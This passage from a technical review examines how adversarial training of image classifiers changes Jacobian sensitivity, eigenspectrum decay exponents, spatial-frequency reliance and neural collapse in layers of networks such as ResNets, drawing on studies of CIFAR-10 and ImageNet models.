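To measure the effect, Roth and colleagues trained seven-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 in four ways: standard training, adversarial training, standard training with a penalty on the Jacobian's operator norm at each training image, and standard training with a penalty on the largest singular value of each weight matrix. They set each penalty's strength so that the network's clean accuracy matched the adversarially trained network's. They then computed all the singular values of the penultimate layer's Jacobian for 200 test images and their adversarial versions.

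Adversarial training and the Jacobian penalty both reduced the Jacobian's singular values considerably. The penalty on weight matrices had almost no effect on them and added little robustness. It limits only an upper bound on sensitivity, the product of the layers' largest singular values. This bound can be far above the sensitivity at any real image, so a network can lower it without becoming less sensitive at those images.

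Networks trained with the Jacobian penalty were as robust to ten-step attacks as adversarially trained networks. This also held for a larger network, WideResNet-28-10. The two methods were matched on clean accuracy, which removes a common confound from the comparison. Using more attack steps did not change the conclusions, although a stronger suite such as AutoAttack might reveal a difference between the two methods.

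As the theory predicts, the perturbations in every trained network aligned most strongly with the leading singular vectors of the Jacobian and less with those with smaller singular values. In standard networks, the largest singular value grew as the input moved away from the original image, but in adversarially trained networks it stayed low near that image.

Adversarial training enlarged the linear regions around test images but not around images of random noise. It therefore does not make the network smoother everywhere, which is one reason why a bound over all inputs is a poor measure of its effect.

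Smaller singular values in a hidden layer do not by themselves prove that a network is more robust. If training halved all of a layer's activity and doubled the weights of the final classifier, every singular value of the layer's Jacobian would halve, but the network's output would stay the same. The attacks on the whole network show that robustness did increase, but not how much of the reduction in the penultimate layer's singular values came from a uniform shrinking of its activity, which would leave every measure of the spectrum's shape unchanged.

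### Lower sensitivity can steepen or flatten the spectrum

For a linear layer, the relation between sensitivity and variance is exact. If the layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, and the input has covariance Σ, the activity has covariance

$$C = W\,\Sigma\,W^{\top}$$

The Jacobian is W for every image, so sensitivity depends only on the gains. The eigenspectrum also depends on the input variance that each gain multiplies.

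Two simple cases with invented numbers illustrate the difference, though they do not model any trained network. The input has two independent directions with variances of 100 and 1, and a layer multiplies each by its own gain. In both cases, training reduces only the larger gain.

| Case | Gains | Output variances | Ratio of variances | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, before | 0.1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 | 2 |
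| A, after | 0.1 and 0.2 | 1 and 0.04 | 25 | 1.08 |
| B, before | 1 and 0.1 | 100 and 0.01 | 10,000 | 1.0002 |
| B, after | 0.5 and 0.1 | 25 and 0.01 | 2,500 | 1.0008 |

The largest singular value falls from 1 to 0.2 in case A and from 1 to 0.5 in case B, so both layers become less sensitive. Reducing the larger gain makes the spectrum steeper in case A, where that gain acts on the direction with little input variance, and flatter in case B, where it acts on the direction with most of the variance. Halving both gains would also lower sensitivity but would not change the shape of the spectrum.

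Theory alone therefore does not determine which way adversarial training moves the spectrum. In photographs, most of the variance between pixels comes from coarse patterns rather than fine detail. A layer that strongly amplifies fine detail resembles case A, so its spectrum should become steeper with adversarial training, while a layer that responds most strongly to coarse patterns resembles case B. The connection between sensitivity and the spectrum is even looser in deep networks, because their Jacobian changes from image to image and a nonlinear code, such as the circle code, can have any sensitivity without a change in its spectrum.

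### Which directions training defends

Predicting the direction requires knowing which gains adversarial training reduces. For linear classifiers, Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024), in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, worked this out exactly in the limit where the number of examples and the number of input dimensions d both grow in a fixed ratio. In their model, a hidden vector determines the labels, and the classifier learns a weight vector θ from examples. For a training budget of ε, the worst perturbation has a simple form, and training minimizes

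$$\sum_i g\!\left(\frac{y_i\,\theta\cdot x_i}{\sqrt d} - \epsilon\,\frac{\sqrt{\theta^{\top}\Sigma_\delta\,\theta}}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

together with an ordinary penalty on large weights. Here g is a decreasing loss, y is the label (+1 or −1), and Σδ sets how far the training perturbations may reach in each direction. If they may reach equally far in all directions, the second term is proportional to the length of θ, which is also the only singular value of the classifier's Jacobian. Adversarial training thus subtracts an amount proportional to the classifier's sensitivity from the margin of every example.

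Tanner and colleagues then divided the features into a robust group with high variance and a non-robust group with low variance. Training against perturbations of equal size mainly protected the non-robust features, since the robust ones already had larger margins. Protecting the non-robust features even more reduced the share of correctly classified examples that an attack could flip, but it also increased the error on clean examples, and total error under attack did not always fall. When all the features were of a single type, adversarial training barely helped once data were plentiful.

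The loss of accuracy also depended on whether the attacked directions mattered for the task. A strong enough defence removed the effect of attacks concentrated on directions unrelated to the label, without reducing clean accuracy. When the attack targeted directions that helped determine the label, robustness reduced accuracy, and a defence of intermediate strength worked best.

Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, considered only perturbations that leave the true labelling score unchanged. If the inputs are Gaussian with covariance Σ, and an attack has an l2 budget of ε, the probability that such a perturbation can change the classifier's decision is

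$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\epsilon\,\|w_\perp\|}{\sqrt{w^{\top}\Sigma\,w}}\right) - 1$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, w is the classifier's weights and w⊥ is the part of w perpendicular to the true labelling direction. The numerator measures sensitivity to irrelevant changes, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the classifier's output across inputs. Vulnerability depends on the ratio of the two.

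For example, suppose the true labelling direction has an input variance of 100, and the classifier gives a weight of 1 both to it and to one irrelevant direction. With a budget of 5, an attack exists for about 28% of inputs if the irrelevant direction also has a variance of 100, and for about 38% if it has a variance of 1. Vilucchio and colleagues found the same pattern for inputs whose variances follow a power law. Classifiers were more vulnerable when their irrelevant weight was on the tail of the spectrum than when it was near the top.

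Both results make case A more likely, because in both, weight on low-variance directions does the most harm, and reducing gains there steepens the spectrum. But the argument is only suggestive, because these classifiers have a single output and therefore no eigenspectrum of their own. Suppressing a high-variance direction that has no bearing on the label, such as overall brightness in some tasks, would also do little harm to accuracy and could flatten the spectrum, as in case B.

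### Comparisons of trained networks in 2026

Recent experiments on deep networks also measure sensitivity separately from variance. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani (2026), in *Beyond Activation Alignment*, average the matrix JᵀJ over images. The sum of the averaged matrix's diagonal is the total sensitivity, and dividing the matrix by this sum shows how the sensitivity is distributed over directions. They note that two networks may have similar patterns of activity and still respond to different small changes in the image.

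One study compared ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with standard training or one of three adversarial methods: projected gradient descent, TRADES and MART, which emphasizes misclassified examples. It used a 32-dimensional family of smooth image deformations rather than arbitrary pixel changes. For each class, the study found the deformations whose average effect on the penultimate layer differed most between two groups of networks, then applied them to new images and new networks.

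These deformations separated standard networks from all three kinds of adversarially trained network, with mean separation scores of 0.99, 1.22 and 1.14, and did so better than three sets of control deformations. The score was only 0.28 between networks trained with projected gradient descent and those trained with TRADES, and there was little separation between projected gradient descent and MART networks. So adversarial training consistently changes what the penultimate layer responds to, and different versions have broadly similar effects. The test used smooth deformations, so it does not measure sensitivity to the fine perturbations that attacks usually produce.

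In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) measured how far attacks moved the penultimate layer's activations in 48 small networks. Each network had two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 units, and was trained on 1,000 MNIST images. Three networks received standard training. The other 45 covered three kinds of adversarial training at five budgets, with three random seeds for each combination.

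Normalized displacement is the average distance between a layer's responses to the clean and perturbed versions of an image, divided by the median distance between its responses to two different clean images. Dividing by the median distance removes the effect of a general shrinking of activity, which matters because that distance was 31.0 in the standard networks but 23.1 in those trained with the fast gradient sign method at a budget of ε = 16/255. This method changes every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the loss.

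The comparison covers 45 combinations of training method, attack and budget. The adversarially trained networks had an average displacement no larger than that of the standard networks in every combination. Under the strongest fast gradient sign attack, for example, displacement was 0.414 after standard training, 0.300 after l-infinity training and 0.206 after fast gradient sign training.

The defences ranked differently on accuracy and displacement, however. When Ismalej and colleagues tested each network against the attack used in its own training, l-infinity training lost the least accuracy. But from the middle budget upwards, it had the largest displacement of the three defences, averaged over all attacks. They conclude that a defence can score well on accuracy even when its representations move a long way.

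Much of this disagreement comes from the unequal difficulty of the attacks. The l-infinity attack in this study divides the gradient by its largest entry, so usually only one pixel value changes by the full budget. At 16/255, its perturbations had an average l2 length of 0.32, compared with 1.33 for the fast gradient sign method. The accuracy lost at this budget level, in percentage points, shows the effect:

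| Training | Under its own attack | Under the fast gradient sign attack | Under the l-infinity attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | – | 59.7 | 12.7 |
| Fast gradient sign | 18.6 | 18.6 | 4.1 |
| l2 | 22.0 | 23.1 | 5.0 |
| l-infinity | 8.9 | 37.8 | 8.9 |

When all the networks face the same attack, l-infinity training is the weakest of the three defences by both accuracy and displacement. Under the strongest fast gradient sign attack, it reduced displacement by 28% relative to the standard networks, but reduced the loss of accuracy by only 16%. A small displacement can still cause a misclassification if the image lies close to a class boundary, so lower sensitivity does not necessarily bring a proportional gain in robust accuracy.

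The main displacement results also come from a three-dimensional embedding of the activity rather than from the 64 units, and the embedding distorts small distances. Under the fast gradient sign attack at 16/255, the clean version of a perturbed image was among its ten nearest clean neighbours 87% of the time in the standard networks' raw activity, but only 25% of the time in the embedding. All the attacks took a single step, so they may have missed the directions of greatest sensitivity. The study used three seeds per combination and fully connected networks trained on 1,000 digits, so it is better evidence that displacement falls than of how much it falls in the convolutional networks whose eigenspectra researchers have measured.

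## Matched comparisons in early and middle layers

Fine detail accounts for little of the variance in photographs, so if adversarial training mainly weakens a layer's response to that detail, the layer's eigenspectrum should fall faster. Kong and colleagues tested this in 2022, in what still appears to be the most detailed comparison of spectra in the early and middle layers of robust and standard networks.

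### Two pairs, layer by layer

Kong and colleagues compared standard and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 and the smaller ResNet-18, all trained on ImageNet. The robust ResNet-50 was trained with a perturbation budget of 3 in l2, and the robust ResNet-18 with a much smaller budget of 0.5/255 in l-infinity. Changing all 150,528 pixel values of a standard-size ImageNet image by 0.5/255 moves it an l2 distance of about 0.76, roughly a quarter of the ResNet-50's budget.

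Kong and colleagues found a larger alpha in the robust network across the layers of both pairs, using 2,816 ImageNet photographs and components 10 to 999. They plot the exponents for each layer instead of listing them, and describe the difference as slight. In their discussion, they locate the increase in the shallow and middle convolutional layers. Even in the robust networks, alpha stayed well below 1, its approximate value in visual cortex.

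A small increase in alpha shifts only a modest share of the variance from weak components to strong ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a layer has 1,000 components and that alpha rises from 0.7 to 0.8. The components beyond the hundredth would then hold 47% of the variance instead of 56%, and the robust layer would still resemble its standard counterpart much more than visual cortex.

There is less evidence about dimension than about decay. Kong and colleagues counted components directly only in their test of image resolution. They used the count to compare networks with macaque neurons, and the networks needed more components to reach 75% of the variance.

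### Forty networks

Kong and colleagues then asked whether alpha tracks robustness over a wider range of networks. They collected 26 standard networks, from AlexNet to DenseNets, and 14 robust ones. Not all of the robust networks used the usual form of adversarial training. One ResNet-50 used TRADES, another saved computation by reusing gradients between training steps, and a third used only a penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.

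Kong and colleagues measured robustness as the average accuracy under 20-step projected gradient attacks in three norms, with budgets of 1/1020 in l-infinity, 0.15 in l2 and 40 in l1 (the sum of the absolute changes). These budgets are very small. The l-infinity budget is a sixteenth of the 4/255 used to train several of the robust networks. They chose small budgets because larger ones would have reduced most networks to chance accuracy, leaving little variation to correlate with alpha.

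Each network contributed a single alpha, from the layer that best predicted the activity of neurons in macaque V1, the primary visual cortex. The correlation between alpha and accuracy under attack depended on the regression method that picked this layer:

| Method used to pick the layer | Correlation of alpha with accuracy under attack | p |
|---|---|---|
| Partial least squares | 0.362 | 0.022 |
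| Ridge regression | 0.159 | 0.327 |

Accuracy under attack accounts for about 13% of the variation in alpha with the first method and about 2.5% with the second. Alpha varies with depth, so if two layers predict the neurons almost equally well, a small change in the regression can change which layer is selected, and with it the network's alpha. How well a network predicted the neurons correlated much more strongly with its robustness than alpha did, at 0.772 with partial least squares and 0.696 with ridge regression.

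Alpha and robustness may still be related across architectures, despite the result in the second row of the table. If the 40 networks were independent, the 95% confidence intervals around the two correlations would run from about 0.06 to 0.61 and from about −0.16 to 0.45, so they would overlap widely. The true uncertainty is larger because many of the networks belong to the same families.

The pattern was more consistent within architectures. When Kong and colleagues compared each robust network with its standard counterpart, the robust network generally had the larger alpha, whichever regression method they used to choose the layer.

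The weak correlation across networks and the consistent difference within pairs are compatible, because architectures differ in alpha for reasons unrelated to robustness, such as width, depth and the position of the chosen layer. Suppose that alpha varies between architectures with a standard deviation of 0.15 and that robust training always adds 0.05. The robust network then has the larger alpha in every pair. But if 14 of 40 networks are robust, and all equally so, the correlation between alpha and robustness is only about 0.16. This invented example shows that a real effect of training can produce only a weak correlation across mixed architectures, and why alpha is a poor guide to which of two different architectures is more robust.

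The paired result is also weaker than the number of pairs suggests. At least four of the robust networks are ResNet-50s, and the PyTorch collection that supplied the standard networks has only one natural match for them. If that standard ResNet-50 had an unusually small alpha, all of these pairs would show an increase.

### What the pairs did not hold fixed

Kong and colleagues measured one trained network per condition, so the narrow error bands on the exponents reflect only the choice of images. Alpha may also vary between networks with the same architecture and training recipe but different random starting weights, and the bands don't include this variation. This matters because the difference Kong and colleagues found is small. It would be better to train several networks per condition, as Ismalej and colleagues did with three random seeds for their small digit classifiers.

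The networks in each pair also came from different sources, the adversarially trained one from a public release of robust ImageNet models and the standard one from the collection distributed with PyTorch. They may therefore differ in training length, learning rate or image augmentation as well as in adversarial training. Kong and colleagues trained some of the other robust ResNet-50s themselves, using different recipes. They trained the TRADES network for 80 passes through the training set and the network with the gradient penalty for 100.

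Mixing sources in this way is common. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) also took its standard ImageNet networks from PyTorch and compared them with ResNet-50s adversarially trained with a separate recipe. That recipe set weight decay, a penalty on large weights, to 0.0005, five times the value Kong and colleagues used for TRADES. Weight decay can itself change how a layer distributes its variance, so the recipe could account for part of a spectral difference between two such networks.

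Training networks with the same recipe but increasing budgets would help separate these effects. If adversarial training causes the increase in alpha, alpha should grow with the budget, at least at first. Kong and colleagues tested a series of l2 budgets for both architectures but report only how well those networks predicted macaque neurons. Prediction improved up to a budget of 0.5 and then levelled off. If alpha followed the same pattern, most of the spectral change would occur at budgets far below the budget of 3 used for the ResNet-50.

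### Swapping eigenvalues between networks

Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, compared a standard ResNet-50 with one adversarially trained with the same l2 budget of 3. They plotted the eigenvalues of both networks at every stage but did not fit exponents, so their work does not give a second estimate of the change in alpha. It does show how much the eigenvalues matter for predicting the responses of V1 neurons.

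They used linear regression to predict the neurons' responses to 135 texture images from the activity of each stage of the network, fitting it on 60% of the images and testing it on the rest. In their theory, the prediction error is a sum over the stage's components:

$$E = \sum_i W_i E_i, \qquad E_i = \frac{\kappa^2}{1-\gamma}\,\frac{1}{(p\lambda_i+\kappa)^2}$$

Here λᵢ is the i-th eigenvalue, p is the number of images used for fitting, and Wᵢ is the share of the neurons' variance along the i-th eigenvector. The constants κ and γ depend on p and on all the eigenvalues. A component with a large eigenvalue has a small Eᵢ because the regression learns it from few images. The eigenvectors in this calculation are patterns across images, so they contain information about which images each component separates that can't be recovered from the eigenvalues alone.

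Because eigenvalues and eigenvectors enter the formula separately, Canatar and colleagues could calculate the error for a hypothetical network with the eigenvalues of one ResNet-50 and the eigenvectors of the other. They did this for all four combinations at 16 stages. The robust network's eigenvectors gave a lower error in both the first eight stages and the last eight. Swapping the eigenvalues made a negligible difference in the first eight stages, but it mattered in the last eight.

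The negligible effect in the early stages could mean either that the two networks had similar eigenvalues there or that the error does not depend on eigenvalues. Another of their experiments makes the second explanation unlikely. Across 32 networks, the error on the V1 data was lower with the first stage's eigenvalues than with the last stage's, whichever stage's eigenvectors were used. The error is therefore sensitive to large differences in spectrum, and the difference between standard and robust networks in the early stages must be small by comparison. This agrees with the slight increase in alpha that Kong and colleagues found. Adversarial training seems to change which images the early components distinguish more than it changes how variance is distributed among them.

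The experiment is limited as evidence about robustness because it measures how well the networks predict neurons, and a swap that does not change this might still affect how a network responds to an attack. The 135 images also yield too few eigenvalues to cover much of the range that Kong and colleagues fitted. The networks again came from different sources, and clean ImageNet accuracy was 80.63% for the standard network and 56.25% for the robust one.

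Canatar and colleagues also report a lower "error mode dimension" for robust networks in late stages. This is a participation ratio of the terms WᵢEᵢ, so it measures how widely the prediction error is spread over components, not the number of directions in the layer's activity.

They also found that comparisons of spectra between layers can depend on the choice of images. In a ResNet-50 with l-infinity adversarial training, eigenvalues fell more slowly in early stages than in late stages when the images were textures, but faster when they showed objects on natural backgrounds.

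At the last stage analysed, the eigenvalues of an untrained ResNet-50 fell much faster than those of a trained one. A steep spectrum can therefore reflect an absence of learned features. Adversarial training may flatten the initial spectrum less than standard training does, which could explain its higher alpha. Testing this in early layers would require measuring the same network before and after each kind of training.

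### Newer evidence on fitted exponents

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the layer-by-layer comparison of robust and standard networks, but recent work on other networks affects how much one can conclude from a difference in fitted alpha.

*Why all roads don't lead to Rome* (2025) measured networks that had learned from images without labels, before and after fine-tuning for image recognition. Before fine-tuning, their spectra followed a power law closely. After fine-tuning, the networks were more accurate, but a power law no longer fitted their spectra well. The same problem may arise in the 40-network comparison, because all but one of its standard networks had learned to classify images from labels. If a standard network's spectrum is more curved than its robust partner's, a difference in alpha may partly reflect that curvature.

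*Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) follows the spectrum of CIFAR-10 through the layers of random and trained networks. It uses all 50,000 training images and no layer with more than 16,384 units, so there are enough images to estimate every eigenvalue. Each measurement is repeated over several seeds. The fit covers components 11 to 200, leaving out the first ten because the average responses to the ten classes dominate the leading eigenvalues of trained networks. According to the paper, its slopes are comparable only within this window.

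The same precaution is difficult to take with ImageNet because the average responses to its 1,000 classes can occupy as many as 999 directions, and the window Kong and colleagues used ends at almost exactly that point. Early layers separate classes only weakly, so their exponents should be largely unaffected. In deeper layers, a difference in alpha between robust and standard networks could reflect how they separate classes as well as how much fine detail they encode.

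The CIFAR-10 images had an exponent of 1.35 in this window. According to *Learning reshapes power-law anisotropy in internal representations* (2026), earlier theory shows that a layer with random weights has the same exponent as its input, apart from logarithmic corrections, so departures from that exponent are evidence of what training did. If ImageNet photographs have a similar exponent, a trained layer with an alpha well below 1 must amplify the weak components of its input relative to the strong ones. A robust layer with a slightly larger alpha would then amplify them slightly less. The same paper treats the exponent as a local property that can change from one component to the next, citing the broken power law in the mouse data.

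Other comparisons of robust and standard training use different measures. *Rethinking the Number of Shots in Robust Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (2022) studied networks that learn new classes from a few examples each. Adding an adversarial loss lowered the intrinsic dimension of their features for clean images. Intrinsic dimension estimates how many independent ways the features vary. It rose with the number of examples, with or without the adversarial loss, so a fair comparison also has to match the amount of data. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) measured the shape of the region that each class's activity occupies. As perturbations grew, these shapes changed less in the more robust networks. This is further evidence of lower sensitivity, but it does not concern the eigenspectrum.

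### Fine detail as an explanation

Kong and colleagues suggest that alpha is larger in robust networks because these networks encode less fine image detail. There is good reason to expect adversarial training to have this effect. *Interpreting Global Perturbation Robustness of Image Models using Axiomatic Spectral Importance Decomposition* (2024) reports that the energy of natural images falls steeply with spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles across the image, while the energy of many perturbations does not. If image energy falls with the square of the frequency and a perturbation has equal energy at all frequencies, the ratio of image energy to perturbation energy is a hundred times lower at 50 cycles per image than at 5. Under attack, a network that relies on coarse patterns therefore has a much stronger signal relative to the perturbation than one that relies on fine detail.

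Kong and colleagues measured which frequencies the units in each network prefer by showing the network 1,000 Gabor patches, which are striped patterns that fade towards their edges. The patches covered ten orientations, ten phases and ten frequencies from 2.5 to 56 cycles per image. For each filter in the layer that best predicted V1, they took the unit at the centre of the map and averaged its responses over orientation and phase. The unit's preferred frequency was the one with the highest average.

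They then compared the distribution of preferred frequencies with a published distribution for neurons in the foveal part of macaque V1. The score is 1 minus the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, so identical distributions score 1:

| Network | Standard | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.763 ± 0.033 | 0.817 ± 0.032 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.771 ± 0.039 | 0.790 ± 0.036 |

The robust networks scored higher because fewer of their units preferred the highest frequency and more preferred intermediate ones. But many units in both kinds of network still preferred the highest frequency, which few macaque neurons do. The ResNet-50 gained more and was trained with a larger perturbation budget, but the two networks also differ in architecture and in the norm of the budget.

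The errors are standard deviations over 1,000 simulated experiments, each sampling 150 units. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a random sample from the standard ResNet-50 would outscore one from the robust ResNet-50 about 12% of the time. For ResNet-18, this would happen about 36% of the time, so the shift between the standard and robust networks is small compared with the variation between samples. As with alpha, the errors do not cover variation between training runs.

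Across the 40 networks, the score correlated with accuracy under attack at 0.544, and at 0.624 when ridge regression was used to choose the layer. Frequency preference therefore correlated more dependably with robustness than alpha, whose correlation became indistinguishable from zero when the regression changed. But the score measures resemblance to macaque neurons, so a network could improve it without shifting all its preferences to lower frequencies.

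Jere, Kumar and Koushanfar (2020), in *A Singular Value Perspective on Model Robustness*, tested how much networks rely on fine detail by removing it from the images. They treated each colour channel as a matrix of pixel values and set all but its k largest singular values to zero. The resulting image has rank k and is often blurry when k is small. They did this to 1,000 ImageNet photographs at every possible rank and recorded the accuracy of two ResNet-50s, one trained normally and one trained adversarially with l-infinity perturbations of up to 4/255.

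The standard network's accuracy rose sharply between ranks 50 and 100 and then levelled off, although those ranks add little that a person would notice. The robust network was less accurate on full images, but its accuracy rose at much lower ranks and did not depend on ranks 50 to 100 in the same way. At low ranks, robust networks were more accurate than standard ones by over 20 percentage points on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Jere and colleagues also report that networks trained on low-rank images were more robust than those trained on the originals.

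Rank in these experiments refers to the image, so a preference for low-rank images does not imply that the activity in any layer has a low effective rank. Image rank also differs from coarseness. An image of fine vertical stripes has a rank of 1 because its rows are identical, while a smooth diagonal edge can require many singular values. Photographs rarely consist of perfect stripes, so low rank and coarseness usually go together in them.

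This evidence supports the claim that robust networks use less fine detail, but it does not show that using less fine detail makes their spectra steeper. The frequency score counts every sampled unit equally, whereas a unit affects the eigenspectrum in proportion to its variance. A unit that responds most to fine stripes may vary little across a set of photographs, because photographs contain little energy at that frequency. Establishing the link would require finding out which image features drive the low-variance components.

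One test would be to blur the photographs without changing their size and measure both networks again. If fine detail explains the difference in alpha, the difference should shrink. In the resolution test of Kong and colleagues, robust networks kept their larger exponents at every image size, but shrinking an image is not the same as blurring it, because a network's filters respond to changes from one pixel to the next and a small photograph still contains those changes.

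Another possible explanation is that robust networks encode fewer features of every kind. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) studied toy models that compress many features into fewer units, so that features have to share directions, which is called superposition. Adversarially trained models had less superposition than standard ones because they dropped more features entirely, and the gap widened as the features became sparser (present less often). These features had no spatial frequency, so a preference for coarse patterns cannot account for the result. If image classifiers behave the same way, a robust layer could lose weak components because it represents fewer features overall, not just less fine detail. The paper did not measure eigenspectra, and nobody has shown that the toy result explains the exponents in a ResNet.

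### Changing frequency reliance directly

Robust networks may encode less fine detail without that being what makes them robust. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ResNet-18s that classify 50 ImageNet categories. The robust networks learned to classify images while matching their penultimate layer to human brain activity, without adversarial training. Networks matched to higher visual areas withstood attacks better than networks matched to earlier ones.

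Shao and colleagues estimated which frequencies each network relied on by attacking it and measuring the frequencies in the successful perturbations, which should concentrate where the network is most sensitive. They then correlated each network's change in reliance with its gain in robustness:

| Frequency band (cycles per image) | Rank correlation with robustness gain |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
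| 7 to 14 | −0.67 |
| 28 to 56 | 0.98 |
| 56 to 112 | −0.81 |

The more robust networks relied less on the finest detail, as Kong and colleagues' explanation would suggest, but the correlation between robustness and reliance on a frequency band did not fall steadily from low to high frequencies. It peaked between 28 and 56 cycles per image, the band that earlier work had found people depend on to recognize objects.

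Shao and colleagues next changed frequency reliance directly. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they scrambled the phase of the frequencies outside a chosen band, which destroys shapes and edges but leaves the amount of energy at each frequency unchanged. Networks trained this way came to rely more on the intact band. Each condition had five training runs with different seeds.

Steering networks towards 28 to 56 cycles per image made them less robust than ordinary networks, and scrambling more of the images reduced robustness further. The near-perfect correlation in that band therefore did not mean that steering towards it would be enough to improve robustness. Steering towards low frequencies left robustness unchanged or improved it modestly, even though it shifted frequency reliance much further than matching to brain activity had. Steering towards both bands together also reduced robustness.

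Shao and colleagues also scrambled individual frequency bands while leaving the others intact. Scrambling the band from 28 to 56 cycles per image lowered robustness, but less than scrambling frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image did. Coarse structure therefore contributes to robustness, but relying on it more is not enough to reproduce the gains of the brain-matched networks. They conclude that the shift in frequency is probably a by-product of learning more human-like representations.

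Adversarial training might use frequency differently, since it acts on sensitivity directly and can reach much larger perturbation budgets. Scrambling training images is less direct, because it can train a network to rely on certain frequencies without training it to pick out the reliable features at those frequencies. The results therefore weaken the idea that ignoring fine detail produces robustness, but they leave open whether it produces the larger alpha. Shao and colleagues did not measure their networks' eigenspectra, but doing so would be a useful test. If steering networks towards low frequencies raised alpha as much as adversarial training does while barely improving robustness, the steeper spectrum in early layers would seem to reflect coarser features rather than cause robustness.

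## Measurements near the output layer

The spectrum of an early layer depends largely on which image features its units encode. Class labels influence the penultimate layer more strongly, because a linear classifier works best when images of one class produce nearly the same activity and images of different classes produce very different activity. With C classes, most of the variance then lies along C − 1 directions, however much fine detail the earlier layers encoded. Measurements in this layer do not show the consistent increase in alpha that Kong and colleagues found in earlier layers.

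### Neural collapse and the spectrum

Papyan, Han and Donoho described the end state of this process in 2020 and named it neural collapse. It appears when a network goes on training after it already classifies every training image correctly. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, set out its four properties:

1. The activity for each training image approaches the mean activity of its class, so variation within classes vanishes.
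2. The class means, measured from the overall mean, have equal lengths and lie at equal angles, as far apart as possible. They form a simplex, in which the cosine of the angle between any two means is −1/(C − 1). For ten classes, the angle is about 96 degrees.
3. The final classifier's weight vector for each class points in the same direction as the class mean.
4. The network assigns each image to the class with the nearest mean.

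The first two properties determine the eigenspectrum. If all classes have the same number of images and every class mean has length r, then

$$\lambda_1 = \dots = \lambda_{C-1} = \frac{r^2}{C-1}, \qquad \lambda_C = \lambda_{C+1} = \dots = 0$$

The participation ratio, effective rank and 99% dimension all equal 9 for CIFAR-10 and 99 for CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs in 100 classes. The first 9 or 99 eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, so a decay exponent cannot describe the spectrum.

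A small departure from full collapse affects these measures very differently. Suppose that a layer has 512 units, that the images belong to ten classes, and that the remaining variation within classes is spread evenly over all 512 directions:

| Share of variance within classes | Participation ratio | Effective rank | 99% dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 9.1 | 9.5 | 9 |
| 2% | 9.4 | 10.7 | 256 |
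| 5% | 10.0 | 13.3 | 410 |

Variation within real classes is less even, so the 99% dimension would rise more gradually. But it would still depend mainly on weak variation within classes, which barely affects the participation ratio.

How far real networks collapse depends on the data and the training. *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* (2024) proves that variation within classes vanishes in certain wide networks that end in at least two linear layers. However, *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found no strong evidence of collapse within ordinary training lengths, either in a ResNet-50 on two image datasets or in the language model BERT on two text datasets. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) compares earlier measurements of the ratio of within-class to between-class variance,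 which was about 0.0001 for MNIST but above 1 for a reduced version of ImageNet. On difficult datasets, the penultimate layer may therefore use many more than C − 1 directions.

### Collapse in robust networks

Su and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and VGG networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using either standard or adversarial training. They repeated each condition three times and trained for 400 passes through the data, long enough for the networks to fit every training image. The main perturbation budget was 8/255 in the l-infinity norm.

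After standard training, the networks collapsed on clean training images, and random noise about as large as the attack barely changed this arrangement. Adversarial perturbations destroyed it by moving an image's activity away from its own class mean and into nearly the same direction as another class's mean. A standard network can therefore have an extremely simple, low-dimensional penultimate layer and still have a robust accuracy of 0%.

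Adversarially trained networks collapsed too, on both clean and perturbed training images. The two sets of class means formed the same simplex, although the perturbed images were more scattered around it. If both networks in a matched pair collapsed completely, their spectra on clean training images would have the same shape, even though only one was robust.

With TRADES, both terms of the loss fell close to zero, but the measures of collapse stayed about ten times further from their limit than after adversarial training, and no simplex formed. Su and colleagues conclude that robust classification does not require neural collapse.

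Neither kind of network collapsed fully on test images, and robust networks were further from collapse than standard ones, probably because they generalize less well from their training images. *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities* (Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) reports an adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 whose clean accuracy was 100% on training images and 87.6% on test images, and whose robust accuracy was 98.2% and 44.2%. The robust network of a pair might therefore have more variation within classes, and a larger 99% dimension, when the spectrum is measured on test images.

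Later defences arrange the classes in opposite ways. *3D-ANC* (2025) pushes class centres towards equal angles to protect classifiers of three-dimensional point clouds. *CCAR* (2026) pushes features away from the simplex and into separate blocks of dimensions, arguing that the nearly empty regions between blocks absorb perturbations. Equal angles do not seem to be enough for robustness, because the simplices in standard networks are fragile. But a network need not avoid simplices to be robust, since adversarially trained networks form robust ones.

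### Decay exponents in the penultimate layer

Schaeffer and colleagues measured penultimate-layer eigenspectrum exponents in an unreviewed 2019 course project. They ran eleven standard networks from five families, including AlexNet, VGG and ResNet, on 3,000 random ImageNet photographs. All eleven spectra fell faster than 1/n, although adversarial attacks easily fool networks of this kind.

The researchers fitted most of their exponents to components 10 to 316 because many of the spectra dropped steeply after that. They attributed the drop to the size of the layers, most of which had around 1,000 units. But 3,000 images can give a layer of 1,000 units up to 1,000 non-zero eigenvalues, so size alone does not explain a drop at 316. The fitted range also lies within the 999 dimensions that the means of ImageNet's 1,000 classes can span, so the exponents may partly describe how the networks space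 the classes, for example by placing dog breeds close together and far from vehicles.

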